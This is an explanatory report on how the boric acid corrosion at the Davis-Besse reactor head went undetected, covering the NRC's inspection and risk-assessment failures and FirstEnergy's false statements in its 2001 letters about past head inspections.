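Larger openings in the structure around the head would have made all three inspections easier. Plant staff first requested them in March 1990, following a proposal from the manufacturer. The plant cancelled the request in September 1992, saying that powerful cameras made the openings unnecessary and that workers had cleaned the head successfully in the previous three outages. Staff submitted a new request in May 1994. Review groups at the plant postponed it at least 11 times, and the plant had still not cut the openings when workers found the cavity.

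The stated reasons for the delays were that safety did not require the change and that some other Babcock and Wilcox plants had not made it either. Goyal's email called Davis-Besse the only plant of its make without access doors, which suggests that the second reason no longer held when he wrote. The first reason was circular, because the plant judged the openings unnecessary for safety on the belief that the head was in good condition, which it could not properly check without them. The task force attributed the delays mainly to cost.

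### How flange leaks explained everything

Flange leaks were a reasonable first explanation for the acid on the reactor head, because the flanges at Davis-Besse had leaked for years. The plant replaced their gaskets over five refuelling outages and sometimes restarted with known flange leaks. Staff were therefore used to seeing acid on the head, and they believed it was harmless while dry. Some also thought it was safe to leave acid at the centre because they believed the nozzles there were unlikely to crack. A 1994 report in the NRC's technical series had contradicted that belief, but the staff the task force interviewed did not know about the report.

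The plant's inspections stopped supporting the theory that the acid came from leaking flanges. In 1996 staff found no leaking flanges and concluded that the acid was left over from earlier fuel cycles. In 1998 they found only minor leakage, gave the same explanation, and took the acid's rusty colour as a sign of age. They found no flange leaks during the 1999 shutdown, but many staff still named such leaks as a cause of the dirty coolers and filters.

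In 2000 engineers identified five suspect flanges, which again seemed to support the theory that the acid came from leaking flanges. Four showed positive signs of leakage. At the fifth, G9, the engineers found acid underneath the flange but none on its vertical surfaces. They recorded a high probability that the drive mechanism there was leaking, and repaired the flange. G9 belongs to nozzle 3, which is beside the cavity. The task force found no record that anyone had considered whether the acid at G9 might have come up from the nozzle.

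The theory that the acid came from leaking flanges had become almost impossible to disprove, because when nobody could find a leaking flange, the acid could be blamed on an old leak. The obvious test was to clean the whole head, repair every flange and see whether acid came back, but the plant never did this. It did have similar but weaker evidence, because the deposits had grown between 1994 and 1998 while flange leakage was slight or absent. The task force thought this strongly suggested a leaking nozzle.

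### What the inspectors made of it

The two resident inspectors had the best chance to see the pattern. A FirstEnergy official told GAO that in 2000 he had shown one of them a report containing photographs of the rust-coloured acid. The inspector said he did not remember this but had no reason to doubt it. He said he would not have thought the condition significant at the time and had assumed the company would deal with the head before restarting the reactor. The other resident inspector said much the same.

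The former senior resident inspector told the task force that he had known about acid on the head at the start of the outage, but remembered it as white crystals, and not many of them. He did not tell his supervisor. He had investigated the corroded spray valve the year before and formed a good opinion of the plant's corrosion programme, so he trusted the plant to handle this too.

None of the inspectors whom the task force interviewed had received training in boric acid corrosion or the cracking of Alloy 600. The NRC had a procedure for inspecting plants' corrosion programmes, but it was optional, and inspectors had used it at only 15 reactors in ten years. The NRC cancelled it for lack of use on 17 September 2001, about six weeks after issuing the bulletin on cracked nozzles. GAO found that the regional inspector who oversaw the plant's work on the head in 2000 did not know of the NRC's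 bulletins and letters on boric acid, although the agency issued only about six such documents a year on all subjects.

The NRC had few people available to look harder. From November 1998 to October 1999, when the problems with the coolers and filters were at their worst, Davis-Besse had one resident inspector instead of two. A supporting engineer's post at the regional office was vacant during both the 1998 and 2000 outages. In 1999 the NRC spent 1,422 inspection hours at the plant, compared with an average of 2,558 at the region's other single-reactor sites. Three other plants in the region were in long shutdowns over safety problems, and managers sent their staff there. More inspectors might not have been enough, as GAO acknowledged, because nobody had flagged the acid as important in the hundreds of reports the plant produced each month.

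### Good grades

NRC managers were willing to leave Davis-Besse with fewer inspectors because they considered it a good performer, and the rating system sustained that opinion. In 1999, five consecutive inspection reports discussed matters related to the leakage. The NRC's summary of plant issues, which managers used for their assessments, included only two entries from those reports. Both praised the company's efforts, and the summary never mentioned the rust. Between February 1997 and March 2000, the regional assessments mentioned leakage once, and the NRC ordered no inspection in response. In meetings to review the plants, managers spent most of their time on those already in trouble.

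After the new system of coloured grades began in April 2000, Davis-Besse received only green ones. The measure for coolant leakage stayed green up to 0.5 gallons a minute, half the permitted limit, so a plant leaking at four times its old rate could still score well. The plant's 1999 leak rate of 0.8 gallons a minute would have earned a white grade and an extra inspection, but the grades did not exist then. The new rules also kept minor matters, including leakage below the limit, out of inspection reports.

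Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2002), a group critical of the nuclear industry, complained that the grades had misled people who looked the plant up on the NRC's website. The grades did have that effect, because green could mean either that inspectors had looked for a problem and found none or that they had never looked, and the public could not tell which.

### Information that stopped short

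A corrosion specialist might have recognised the warning signs that the resident inspectors missed. But GAO found that regional staff did not routinely pass on information they considered unimportant, and it took a specialist to judge how important this information was. The regional branch chief responsible for the plant noted the cooler cleanings and filter changes in his daily log for about three years. He said he normally raised most such matters at a staff meeting that senior managers attended and headquarters staff joined by telephone, but most of the senior managers interviewed did not remember hearing about them.

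The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, investigated the 2000 outage and reported in October 2003. According to GAO, the Inspector General found that poor communication was a primary cause of the failure and that senior regional managers were largely unaware of the repeated reports of leaking acid. The branch chief whose staff oversaw the 2000 inspection of the head, evidently not the official with the log, had not known about the coolers and filters either. He said he might have sent inspectors if anyone had asked his staff to look into them.

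The NRC had another chance to notice the problem in February 2001, when one of its teams reviewed how well the plant corrected its own faults. The team chose its cases from a list of shortened condition reports. The entry for the acid found on 6 April 2000 mentioned leakage from the openings in one line, without giving its colour or quantity, and the team did not choose it. Regional managers could have suggested the case but did not.

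### Did the NRC lack accurate information?

The NRC told GAO that it depended on operators for accurate information, which is a weak defence for the years before 2001. Some of what FirstEnergy wrote was certainly wrong, including the description of a clean head in the newsletter and audit and the cause given for the deposits in the condition reports. In April 2001, several months before the letters that led to the prosecutions, the company also told an NRC commissioner that workers had cleaned and inspected the head in past outages and found no leakage.

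The observations in the condition reports were mostly accurate. The report of 6 April 2000, which NRC staff could have read, gave the colour, thickness and estimated volume of the acid and included photographs. The inspectors also knew that the leak rate had not returned to normal and that steel was rusting somewhere in the building. The task force listed three signs that the NRC had to connect to recognise a leaking nozzle: continuing leakage without a known source, continuing corrosion of carbon steel, and heavy deposits at three successive inspections that flange leaks could not explain. It judged that the resident inspectors had most or all of this information by the 2000 outage.

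## What did FirstEnergy tell the NRC in autumn 2001, and what was false?

In August 2001 the NRC asked FirstEnergy what its engineers had seen on the reactor head and what had blocked their view. They had seen only part of it in 1998 and less in 2000, and boric acid had hidden much of the rest. FirstEnergy replied that the insulation did not impede an inspection and mentioned only some deposits. When the NRC pressed, the company claimed that tapes from 1998 and 2000 covered every nozzle, and when that claim failed it relied on an inspection from 1996. It later admitted making false statements in four of its letters. Geisen conceded at his trial that he had helped to present false and incomplete information, but denied knowing this at the time or meaning to mislead anyone.

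### Oconee and the bulletin

In November 2000, staff at Oconee traced small deposits on the head of Unit 1 to lengthwise cracks, the familiar and less dangerous kind. Early in 2001 they found similar popcorn-like deposits on Units 2 and 3, where some of the cracks ran around the nozzle. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) counted three nozzles with such cracks at Unit 3 and one at Unit 2. The largest crack, at Unit 3, went through the wall and extended 165 degrees around the tube. It was above the weld, where such a crack could cause a blowout.

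The deposits that revealed these cracks were smaller than a cubic inch. Cruden, Ballantine and colleagues write in *Answering Brief for the United States*, the government's written argument in Geisen's appeal, that the NRC had expected much heavier leakage to come before any dangerous crack. After Oconee, it could no longer count on that. To find such small deposits, an engineer needs a clear view of the base of every nozzle, and the metal there must be free of old deposits.

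The NRC (2001) issued Bulletin 2001-01 on 3 August. The agency ranked plants by how much longer they would have to run to match Oconee 3's operating time, adjusted for temperature. Davis-Besse was about three years behind Oconee 3, which put it in the high-risk group along with every other plant within five years. NEI Magazine, a trade journal, later reported that 13 of the country's 69 pressurised water reactors had cracks or were highly susceptible to them. By then, only the operators of Davis-Besse and of Donald C. Cook 2 in Michigan had not yet inspected their reactors.

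Managers at Davis-Besse had prepared a case for delaying an inspection before the bulletin arrived. In June 2001 Geisen approved a memorandum in which Goyal concluded that an inspection for cracks could wait until the spring of 2002. Goyal testified that senior managers had asked for it so that they could justify not inspecting the head if the plant had to shut down earlier for an unrelated reason. He also acknowledged in the memorandum that heavy leakage from a flange had prevented a detailed inspection of the nozzles in 2000. The NRC asked for this information two months after the memorandum, and FirstEnergy left it out of its first reply.

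### How the first letter lost its number

Rodney Cook, the contractor who coordinated the replies, collected the text from the plant's engineers. Siemaszko drafted the account of past inspections. According to the appeals court's opinion, which the NRC filed in its case against Geisen, Siemaszko first wrote that staff had inspected 95 per cent of the nozzles in 2000 and found no evidence of leakage. Goyal questioned the figure because of how much acid was on top of the head, and Siemaszko changed it to "majority of nozzles". When Cook asked what "majority" meant, Siemaszko answered 90 per cent, but Goyal was unhappy with that figure too.

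The 90 per cent figure appears in both drafts that Cook circulated on 23 August. In one of them, *Serial 2731 8-23-01 Prasoon's comments and resolution* (Cook, 2001), Cook answered Goyal's comments. Goyal had objected to a phrase that described the 1998 inspection as a formal leak examination, and Cook removed it. Goyal had also wanted to tell the NRC that if staff could not fully see a nozzle in 2002, they would examine it by other means. Cook replied that he had left this out "for the reasons of my previous e-mail".

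Further on, that draft still contained a similar promise that staff would use ultrasound or another method to examine the inside of the metal on nozzles in any area they could not view. Cook (2001) cut that promise too in the version of *Serial 2731* that incorporated the comments. Either sentence might have led the NRC to ask which nozzles staff expected to be unable to view.

FirstEnergy's letter of 4 September gave no percentage. Goyal's objections had helped to remove a false one, but nobody had replaced it with an accurate figure. The company wrote only that the inspections had covered the bare metal "accessible through the weep holes", the small openings around the base of the head. That wording was hard to fault, but nobody could tell from it how little of the head had been accessible in 2000.

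Other statements in the letter were more specific. Cruden and colleagues compare them with what FirstEnergy knew from its own inspections, and the main differences are these:

| FirstEnergy's statement of 4 September | The plant's records and tapes |
|---|---|
| The insulation "does not impede a qualified visual inspection" | The gap under it narrowed to two inches at the top, where the camera could not reach the nozzles |
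| Staff inspected the head in accordance with the boric acid corrosion procedure | Goyal had recorded in 1996 that staff could not fully carry out the procedure |
| Staff found "some accumulation" of boric acid in 2000 | Acid had flowed out of the openings like lava and blocked five of them, and crews had used iron bars to break it up |
| Crews cleaned the head "to the greatest extent possible" | Deposits remained, in places reaching up to the insulation |
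| The tapes gave no sign of leaks like those at Oconee | Old deposits hid many of the places where such signs would have been |

FirstEnergy disclosed some useful facts. It described the two-inch gap, the openings and the pole-mounted camera. For 1998 it reported an uneven layer of acid with lumps ranging "from brown to white", and the plant taught its own staff that brown acid meant corroding steel. A corrosion specialist who read the letter would have had reason to ask for the tapes.

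### The green sheet

Before each letter went out, the people who had contributed to or reviewed it signed and dated its cover document, known as the green sheet. A signature showed that the signer had approved the letter, but not which facts they had checked or how.

Geisen signed the first green sheet for himself on 28 August and for his supervisor, Steven Moffitt, on 30 August. He testified that he would have read the parts about the plant's design to make sure that they "sounded right", and confirmed that the appropriate members of his staff had signed. One of them, Goyal, testified that he had been uncomfortable about signing because the letter misrepresented how thorough the inspections and cleaning had been, but he eventually signed.

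FirstEnergy admitted the same failing in its *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the Department of Justice. The engineer who wrote in 1996 that staff could not fully carry out the corrosion procedure later approved the letter claiming they had followed it.

The last assurance was an oath. Cook's drafts included a page for Guy Campbell, then the vice president in charge of the plant, to swear that the contents were true "to the best of my knowledge, information and belief". The oath was useful only if accurate information reached Campbell, and Goyal's doubts had not gone beyond the drafting stage.

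### From "100 per cent" to 1996

On 28 September Brian Sheron, the NRC official in charge of the replies to the bulletin, telephoned Campbell. Sheron's staff had found the letter incomplete and confusing, especially about the extent of past inspections. He told Campbell that FirstEnergy needed a better justification or would face a shutdown order in December. Managers then became more involved in the exchange, with Geisen as the main spokesman on past inspections.

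On 3 October Geisen told NRC staff in a conference call that the plant had inspected 100 per cent of the head, and that acid had blocked the view at only five or six nozzles. On 11 October he and other managers briefed the NRC commissioners' technical assistants at the agency's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. According to a slide Geisen compiled, recordings from 1998 or 2000 had "verified" that every nozzle was free of popcorn-like deposits. Siemaszko had not yet finished his nozzle-by-nozzle table, so nobody had complete results to support the slide.

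Moffitt testified that after they returned to Ohio, Geisen told him the slide was mistaken and that the complete inspection was the one in 1996. They decided to correct the error in later submissions.

In its letter of 17 October, FirstEnergy corrected the earlier false claim. It acknowledged for the first time that staff had viewed only 50 of the 69 nozzles in 1998 and 45 in 2000, because boric acid obscured the rest. The 2000 inspection had therefore covered about 65 per cent of the nozzles, not the 90 per cent given in the drafts eight weeks earlier. But FirstEnergy also made a new false claim, that staff had viewed 65 nozzles in 1996 and that the three inspections together amounted to "a whole head visual inspection".

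Siemaszko's table, attached to the letter, gave a result for each nozzle in 1998 and 2000. "No leak recorded" meant that the inspection was on tape. "No leak observed" meant that someone had judged the view satisfactory and saw no need to record it. The table listed nozzles hidden under acid as "flange leak evident", a label FirstEnergy used to present the acid as having a known and harmless source, though nobody could see the nozzles beneath it.

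The table had no results for individual nozzles for 1996. Siemaszko had not seen the head that year and relied on what others told him. According to a footnote, staff had inspected the entire head, but nobody could match the views to particular nozzles because the tape was "void of head orientation narration". In fact, Goyal had narrated the camera's position on the tape. The false footnote gave the NRC a reason not to expect results for each nozzle from the inspection FirstEnergy now relied on most.

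On 24 October, FirstEnergy repeated the claim at a public meeting in Rockville. In his slides, Geisen told the NRC that staff had inspected all but four nozzles in 1996 and found no leakage.

### What the tapes showed

Melvin Holmberg, an NRC reactor inspector, later went through all three tapes for the agency's investigation. He made a map of the head, numbered the nozzles, and recorded which ones he could see and how well. Prosecutors called him as an expert witness. The table sets his counts beside the numbers that FirstEnergy gave in October 2001, each out of 69:

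| Inspection | Viewed, according to FirstEnergy | Visible on the tape, according to Holmberg | Visible well enough for a qualified visual examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

It is fairer to compare FirstEnergy's numbers with the middle column than with the last, because, as the appeals court pointed out, the company had written that staff "viewed" the nozzles, without claiming that each view met the bulletin's standard. For 1998 the difference is seven nozzles, and two careful people might differ by that many when judging glimpses at the edge of the picture. For 2000 FirstEnergy's number is nearly double Holmberg's, which differences of judgement can hardly explain.

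Staff may have seen some nozzles on the monitor that were not recorded on tape, which is a possible defence of Siemaszko's "no leak observed" entries. That could explain part of the gap between the entries and the tapes for 1998 and 2000, but not the 1996 number, because Goyal taped that whole inspection. He estimated at the time that he had seen 50 to 60 per cent of the head, and the tape shows some nozzles buried in boric acid.

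Holmberg's stricter count still matters because the NRC needed to know whether the nozzles were leaking, and a partial view of a nozzle couldn't rule out a leak. His figures for the three years add up to 51, so even if no nozzle was counted in more than one year, at least 18 of the 69 had never been seen well enough to rule out a leak. Excluding the four nozzles that FirstEnergy left out of its count, the same was true of at least 14 of the 65 it claimed.

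It is harder to say whether FirstEnergy's explanation for the acid was false. In the 17 October letter, the company called the deposits "clearly attributable" to leaking flanges. James Davis, a materials engineer who testified for the government, thought the crack in nozzle 3 would have left visible deposits by 1998 and possibly by 1996. Daniel Bullen, whose firm had prepared a report for FirstEnergy's insurance claim, testified for the defence. He believed that very little coolant had escaped at the cavity until mid-2001 and that one flange could have deposited a great deal of acid before the 2000 outage. If he was right, flanges may have produced more of the acid than Davis supposed. The word "clearly" was still unjustified, because Goyal had reported in 1996 that he could not easily tell flange leaks from nozzle leaks. Bullen's theory also does not affect the question of how many nozzles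 the staff had seen.

### Seven and a half years

FirstEnergy needed the 1996 inspection because its safety argument counted forward from it. In the 17 October letter the company reasoned as follows:

1. Every nozzle was free of leaks at the 1996 outage, so the earliest a crack could have developed was May 1996.
2. In the worst case, a crack through the wall would take 7.5 years to grow around the nozzle to an unsafe size.
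3. The reactor was therefore safe until about November 2003, some 19 months after the planned shutdown.

If the last clean inspection had been one outage earlier, almost all of that margin would have disappeared. Counting 7.5 years from May 1994, two years before the May 1996 date, gives a limit of November 2001, before the NRC's deadline and while FirstEnergy was still arguing for more time. Even if the earlier outage had ended as late as December 1994, the limit would have been June 2002, two or three months after the planned shutdown. These dates are calculated from FirstEnergy's own growth time.

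By its own count, FirstEnergy missed 19 nozzles in the 1998 inspection and 24 in the 2000 inspection. A nozzle that staff had seen clean in either year had a later starting date and plenty of time left. For any nozzle missed in both years, only the 1996 inspection could provide a starting date, and the 1996 tape was not good enough for at least some of those nozzles.

FirstEnergy used the same assumption in its letter of 1 November, which submitted a probabilistic risk assessment, a calculation of how likely an accident was. The company wrote that "the entire head was visible" in 1996. In its agreement with the Department of Justice, it admitted that this was false and that the assessment partly depended on it. It also admitted that the engineer who had carried out the incomplete inspection had assured the person who wrote the assessment that the assumption was correct. That engineer was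 Goyal, who testified at Geisen's trial that he had told Siemaszko he "did not inspect 100 percent of the nozzles". Both accounts may be true, in which case Goyal gave the correct information to Siemaszko, who was compiling the table, but not to the person who wrote the assessment.

The crack-growth argument was also narrower than its conclusion suggested. FirstEnergy calculated when a nozzle might break off and leave the head, but not how fast acid from a leak might dissolve the steel around the nozzle. The company offered little more on the danger of corrosion than its belief that the acid had come from flanges and was dry.

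### The four nozzles at the centre

FirstEnergy counted 65 nozzles instead of 69 because it excluded nozzles 1 to 4, at the top of the head, based on how the manufacturer had installed them. Workers chilled each tube in liquid nitrogen, placed it in a hole about a thousandth of an inch too narrow, and let it expand as it warmed until it gripped the steel. In a running reactor, heat and pressure open a small gap between the tube and the steel, through which leaking coolant can escape and leave a deposit on the surface. If no gap opens, a leak leaves no deposit there, and a visual inspection cannot detect it.

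FirstEnergy changed its position on these gaps twice in three months. In the August drafts, Cook wrote that even the tightest nozzle should open enough to show a leak. In October, FirstEnergy cited a new analysis by a contractor, Structural Integrity Associates, which found a sufficient gap at 65 nozzles but could not assure one at nozzles 1 to 4. The company argued that these four posed little risk because no other operator had reported a crack running around a nozzle at the centre of a head.

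In March 2001, Goyal had emailed Geisen and others that nozzles 1 to 5 came from the same batch of metal as all the cracked nozzles at Oconee 3. In 2002, nozzles 1, 2 and 3 turned out to have cracks right through their walls. FirstEnergy had left these three leaking nozzles out of its inspection count.

On 15 November Mark McLaughlin, a Davis-Besse employee, emailed Geisen an updated version of the contractor's analysis, which now showed a gap at all 69 nozzles. This removed the technical reason for the exclusion, because a leak at the centre would have left a visible deposit and staff had not inspected the area well enough to rule one out. According to Allen Hiser, the NRC branch chief who reviewed the replies, Geisen did not disclose the new analysis at the public meeting on 28 November. Geisen repeated there that all but four nozzles "were inspected in 1996". The next day he presented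 the new result to FirstEnergy's own nuclear review board.

### Selected pictures

The NRC was still not satisfied, and on 30 October it asked for more information in a letter, *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* (2001). FirstEnergy sent two conflicting serial letters the same day. The company wrote in one that staff had viewed 65 of 69 nozzles in 1996, and in the other that they had inspected "100% of nozzles".

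The letter that gave the figure of 65 also falsely stated that staff had cleaned the head in 2000 to allow a good inspection of the bare metal in April 2002. FirstEnergy later admitted that staff had not cleaned the entire head, and that some employees had received a consultant's letter in September 2001 describing substantial deposits at the top. Some of those employees then approved FirstEnergy's letter.

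The letter that claimed 100 per cent contained stills from the three tapes. Siemaszko chose them and Geisen wrote the captions. Geisen called the 1996 pictures "representative" and the head "relatively clean". Hiser testified that none of the pictures showed the large piles of acid he later saw on the tapes. A caption to a picture from 2000 referred to the extent of the build-up visible behind nozzle 19, although other images from that inspection showed far more.

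One 1996 picture showed a pile of acid near the top of the head. Geisen wrote in the caption that the pile was near flanges that had leaked before, and that someone had "verified" it was not active or wet. He told investigators he got this from Edward Chimahusky, an engineer. Chimahusky testified that he had inspected only the flanges above the insulation and that nobody had consulted him about the replies to the bulletin. Prosecutors charged that nobody had checked in 1996 whether the pile was wet.

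In the same caption, Geisen also argued that the acid must have come from a flange, because the contractor's analysis did not assume that leaks from the nozzles there would be visible. That analysis was the reason FirstEnergy did not have to inspect the central nozzles, and Geisen was using it as evidence that they were sound. The updated analysis of 15 November also invalidated this argument.

On the evening of 8 November Geisen showed NRC staff some of the tapes. He held the remote control, playing a minute or five minutes at a time and skipping forward in between. Hiser recalled seeing parts of the 1996 and 1998 tapes and said that, in retrospect, these had been "the good portions". But Geisen testified that he had shown the whole 1996 tape. Both men agreed that Geisen could not explain which part of the head they were looking at.

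Geisen did not show the 2000 tape. According to Hiser, Geisen said it was even worse than the others, so he would not bother showing it. Hiser did not think at the time that Geisen was hiding anything, and the remark fits poorly with a plan to conceal the tape's contents. But Geisen did not leave the tapes with the NRC, so its staff could not study them on their own. On 14 November Siemaszko met the staff to review the tapes and gave further assurances about the past inspections.

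At the 28 November meeting FirstEnergy offered to shut down on 16 February 2002, six weeks earlier than planned. It also promised to examine every nozzle visually and with methods such as ultrasound, and to replace the head at the first opportunity. Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station's *Supplemental Information Regarding Inspection Plans and Commitments* records what plant staff had discussed with the NRC by telephone that week. The NRC accepted the new date on 4 December, citing all of FirstEnergy's letters.

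### What the public could see

Part of this exchange was public. Government lawyers describe the 24 October meeting as public, and the NRC's *Status of the Staff's Review* describes the 28 November meeting the same way. At the 14 November meeting, the NRC (2001) used a form directing staff to make the handouts public as soon as possible. An NRC document list includes summaries of the meetings on 8 and 14 November and a record of a conference call on 15 November. The serial letters went to the NRC's Document Control Desk, and the agency normally publishes such correspondence unless it contains commercial secrets.

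Other exchanges were less public. FirstEnergy made the "100 per cent" claim by telephone on 3 October, and Geisen showed the tapes at an evening session with NRC staff. The NRC (2002) did not release FirstEnergy's follow-up to the 28 November meeting until 1 January 2002, four weeks after the decision.

An outsider who followed the letters could have noticed that the story was changing. In September FirstEnergy described no real obstacle to inspection, but in October it said that acid had hidden 24 nozzles in 2000. On 30 October it gave two different totals for 1996. But nobody outside could have worked out from these documents which total was right, because the evidence for that was at the plant:

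- the complete tapes, including the one from 2000
- the June 2001 memorandum, in which Goyal acknowledged that staff could not inspect the nozzles in detail in 2000
- the drafts with 95 and 90 per cent, and the engineers' emails about them
- the consultant's letter on the deposits left at the top of the head
- the updated analysis of the gaps around the nozzles

The condition reports were also at the plant, where the NRC had better access than the public. Its resident inspectors could have compared Goyal's 1996 report with the letter of 17 October.

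## Why did the NRC let the plant run until February 2002?

By late November 2001, NRC staff believed Davis-Besse was probably leaking through a cracked nozzle, and they had prepared an order to shut it down. The agency dropped the order because its managers judged that no nozzle was likely to break off before mid-February. None did, but nobody at the NRC had calculated what a leak might do to the steel of the reactor head.

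### The draft order

In mid-September, about two weeks after FirstEnergy's first letter, NRC staff checked the plant against five safety principles and concluded that it met only one. GAO found that the staff's own estimates of the risk kept changing through October and November. Still, by mid-November the staff had finished an order that would have shut down the reactor by 31 December.

The order would have been unusual. As of 2004, the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987, where control room staff had been sleeping on duty. FirstEnergy was also not the only operator to ask for more time in 2001. The NRC gave Donald C. Cook 2 until mid-January because it had already been shut down for about a month that autumn.

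The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), which had complained about the plant's green grades, later obtained internal NRC documents about the order. NIRS chose quotations that supported its case against the agency, but they fill gaps in the official accounts. According to NIRS's *Davis-Besse* (2003), a presentation to the NRC's commissioners, the order was based on a finding that "a potentially hazardous condition may exist". On 20 November the resident inspector reported by email that managers at the plant were cautiously optimistic about waiting until April. This surprised NRC staff, who had given the company the opposite message the week before.

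At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue it. FirstEnergy made its offer the next day.

### What FirstEnergy offered

The company proposed to shut down by 16 February instead of 31 March. This was its most useful concession, because it cut the time the plant would run past the NRC's deadline from about 13 weeks to 7. The other measures did less:

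- **A lower temperature.** FirstEnergy would run the reactor at 598°F instead of 605°F to slow the cracking. One NRC official told GAO that such a small drop would hardly affect a crack in seven weeks, and called the measures "window dressing".
- **A dedicated operator.** One person would stand ready to start emergency cooling by hand if a nozzle broke off. NRC staff thought this would reduce the risk significantly. After accepting the offer, they learned that the operator would have other regular duties too.
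- **Less maintenance on the emergency pumps.** FirstEnergy would put this work off so that the pumps stayed available. NIRS (2002) listed the credit for this measure as a 17 per cent cut in the chance of core damage after a nozzle failure.

Brian Sheron of the NRC called a staff meeting on 28 November and asked whether those present could accept 16 February as the shutdown date. Three people objected. According to the consultants who reviewed the decision for GAO, Sheron then asked whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe to operate until that date, and nobody did.

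The change of question shifted the burden of proof to anyone who objected. Under the first question, they could object because they found the evidence too weak, but under the second they had to claim that there was a danger, which only an inspection could confirm.

The NRC abandoned the order and formally accepted the offer on 4 December. It kept no record of the meeting at which it made the decision. It promised to send FirstEnergy a written assessment in the near future, and sent it a year later, on 3 December 2002.

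### What counted as proof of a leak

A confirmed nozzle leak would have breached the plant's licence and settled the matter. The NRC had no confirmed leak, but its indirect evidence was strong:

- Operators had found cracked, leaking nozzles at all six other reactors of the same make. GAO counted three with cracks running around a nozzle, while the NRC task force counted all but one.
- FirstEnergy had not recently examined all of its nozzles.
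- According to an internal NRC message of 8 November, a FirstEnergy vice president acknowledged a "high likelihood" of leaks.
- FirstEnergy's own analyses suggested between one and nine leaking nozzles.

GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering, made a simpler estimate. Five of the sister reactors had developed leaks in 16 nozzles in about 15 reactor-years. At that rate, Davis-Besse would have developed one or two leaks since April 2000 alone.

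The NRC decided it needed direct proof before ordering a shutdown. GAO called this a Catch-22, because the agency could get that proof only by shutting the plant down and inspecting it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticises the NRC, argued that an agency with such a standard would probably never issue a shutdown order. The director of the NRC's reactor office had told the agency's Inspector General that it was legally difficult to write an order without being certain there were cracks.

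The NRC told GAO in May 2004 that its lawyers had not objected to the draft order and that it had not dropped the order for lack of a legal basis. GAO accepted this. The two accounts are consistent because an order could have rested on either a breach of the licence or a possible hazard. The demand for direct proof ruled out the first ground. The draft order relied on the second, which required no proof of a leak, and managers dropped it because they thought the risk was acceptable. The high standard of proof still mattered because it shifted the decision from compliance with a strict licence to the level of risk, which FirstEnergy could bargain over.

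At least one NRC manager thought the agency already had enough evidence to act. "We could have made an argument for immediate shutdown," the manager wrote to the commissioners, but the agency was using its discretion to let the plant run until 31 December and no longer.

That deadline was hard to defend. Sheron told the consultants that it could as easily have been the end of February or March. Without a technical reason for the date, NRC staff came to feel that they had to prove the plant unsafe, even though the bulletin had asked FirstEnergy to show that it was safe.

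### The five safety principles

The NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a plant that might be dangerous but was not provably breaking a rule. Its staff used Regulatory Guide 1.174, which normally helped them judge requests to change a licence. They justified this by declaring a special circumstance, which was that an operator could follow the existing inspection rules and still miss a cracked nozzle, because the rules did not require removing the insulation over the head. A senior official told GAO that the agency had not really used this process for an operational decision before.

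The table compares the staff's first conclusions with the slides they used in late November, as NIRS quoted them, and with the December 2002 assessment, as the NRC described it to GAO.

| Principle | Mid-September 2001 | Late November 2001 | December 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant meets current regulations | Met | Probably not met, if someone inspected now | Met, because past inspections followed the engineering code |
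| Several barriers still protect the public | Not met | One of three barriers probably degraded, but the containment is large | Met, because all three barriers were "intact and reliable" |
| Safety margins are sufficient | Not met | Margins probably reduced | Met, because even the largest cracks at other plants left a considerable margin |
| The risk of core damage rises only slightly | Not met | A wide range of estimates, some far above the limit | Met |
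| Someone monitors the condition of the head | Not met | Not until an inspection | Not relevant to such a short period |

By the time the NRC dropped the order, its staff had become more doubtful that the plant met the first principle, and they still had serious reservations about the others. GAO found no analysis of how FirstEnergy's measures would help the plant satisfy any of the principles.

The December 2002 assessment is not reliable evidence of how the NRC reasoned in 2001. When the NRC issued it, the agency already knew that one of the three barriers had a hole in it. The assessment was presumably meant to record how the NRC had seen the situation a year earlier, but the staff had said then that a barrier was probably degraded.

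The guide did not rank the principles, explain how to show that a plant met them, or specify what the NRC should do if a plant failed one or several of them.

### The risk estimate

The fourth principle called for a probabilistic risk assessment. NRC staff needed to estimate how often a nozzle would break off and leave a hole two to four inches wide, and how likely core damage would be if one did. They took much of the calculation from FirstEnergy.

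FirstEnergy had started with the same record of leaks at the sister reactors, which gave a rate of about 1.1 new leaks a year. The company spread this rate over 65 nozzles, grouped by how often staff claimed to have inspected them. For each group, it estimated the chance of inspectors missing a leak and the crack growing until the nozzle failed.

The NRC used the same crack growth and failure rates but, by its later account to the consultants, did not count the chance that an inspection would have caught a cracked nozzle. That raised the estimated frequency of a nozzle failure about 13-fold, to 34 in 1,000 per year. Jin Chung of the NRC then cut it to 20 in 1,000 by replacing a pessimistic assumption about how cracks behave with a mid-range one, to "reflect best estimate rather than 75 percentile fracture mechanics".

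| | FirstEnergy | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that a nozzle breaks off | 2.6 in 1,000 | 20 in 1,000 |
| Chance that core damage follows | 2.7 in 1,000 | 2.7 in 1,000 |
| Added risk of core damage per year | 7 in a million | 54 in a million |
| Added risk over seven weeks | 0.9 in a million | 7 in a million, rounded down to 5 |

Each annual risk is the product of the two numbers above it. The last row multiplies that by 0.13, the fraction of a year between 31 December and 16 February. (FirstEnergy's seven-week figure follows from its annual one.)

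GAO's consultants found several faults in this work. They criticised FirstEnergy for leaving out the four central nozzles. The company had also assumed a 5 per cent chance that an inspection would miss a leak, when its contractor, Framatome, had estimated 6 to 11 per cent, though this error hardly changed the result.

The NRC's two adjustments, Chung's reduction and the final rounding, mattered more because both lowered the estimate. Without them, the seven-week figure would have been about 12 in a million. Chung's reason may have been sound, but in February 2004 the NRC could not give the consultants any explanation beyond his one phrase.

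Few people at the agency knew where the key number, the nozzle failure rate, came from. In the interviews the consultants drew on, about a dozen people involved in the decision variously credited the rate to FirstEnergy, Framatome and William Shack of Argonne National Laboratory. Shack had simulated crack growth for the NRC, but his figures did not match the rate the agency used, and the NRC had apparently set his work aside as preliminary.

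The most serious fault in the arithmetic was the lack of a proper margin of error. NRC officials told the consultants that the results were accurate to within a factor of two or three, but gave no basis for this. In slides from late November, the staff had estimated the added risk at 1.1 to 130 in a million per year, so the highest estimate was more than 100 times the lowest.

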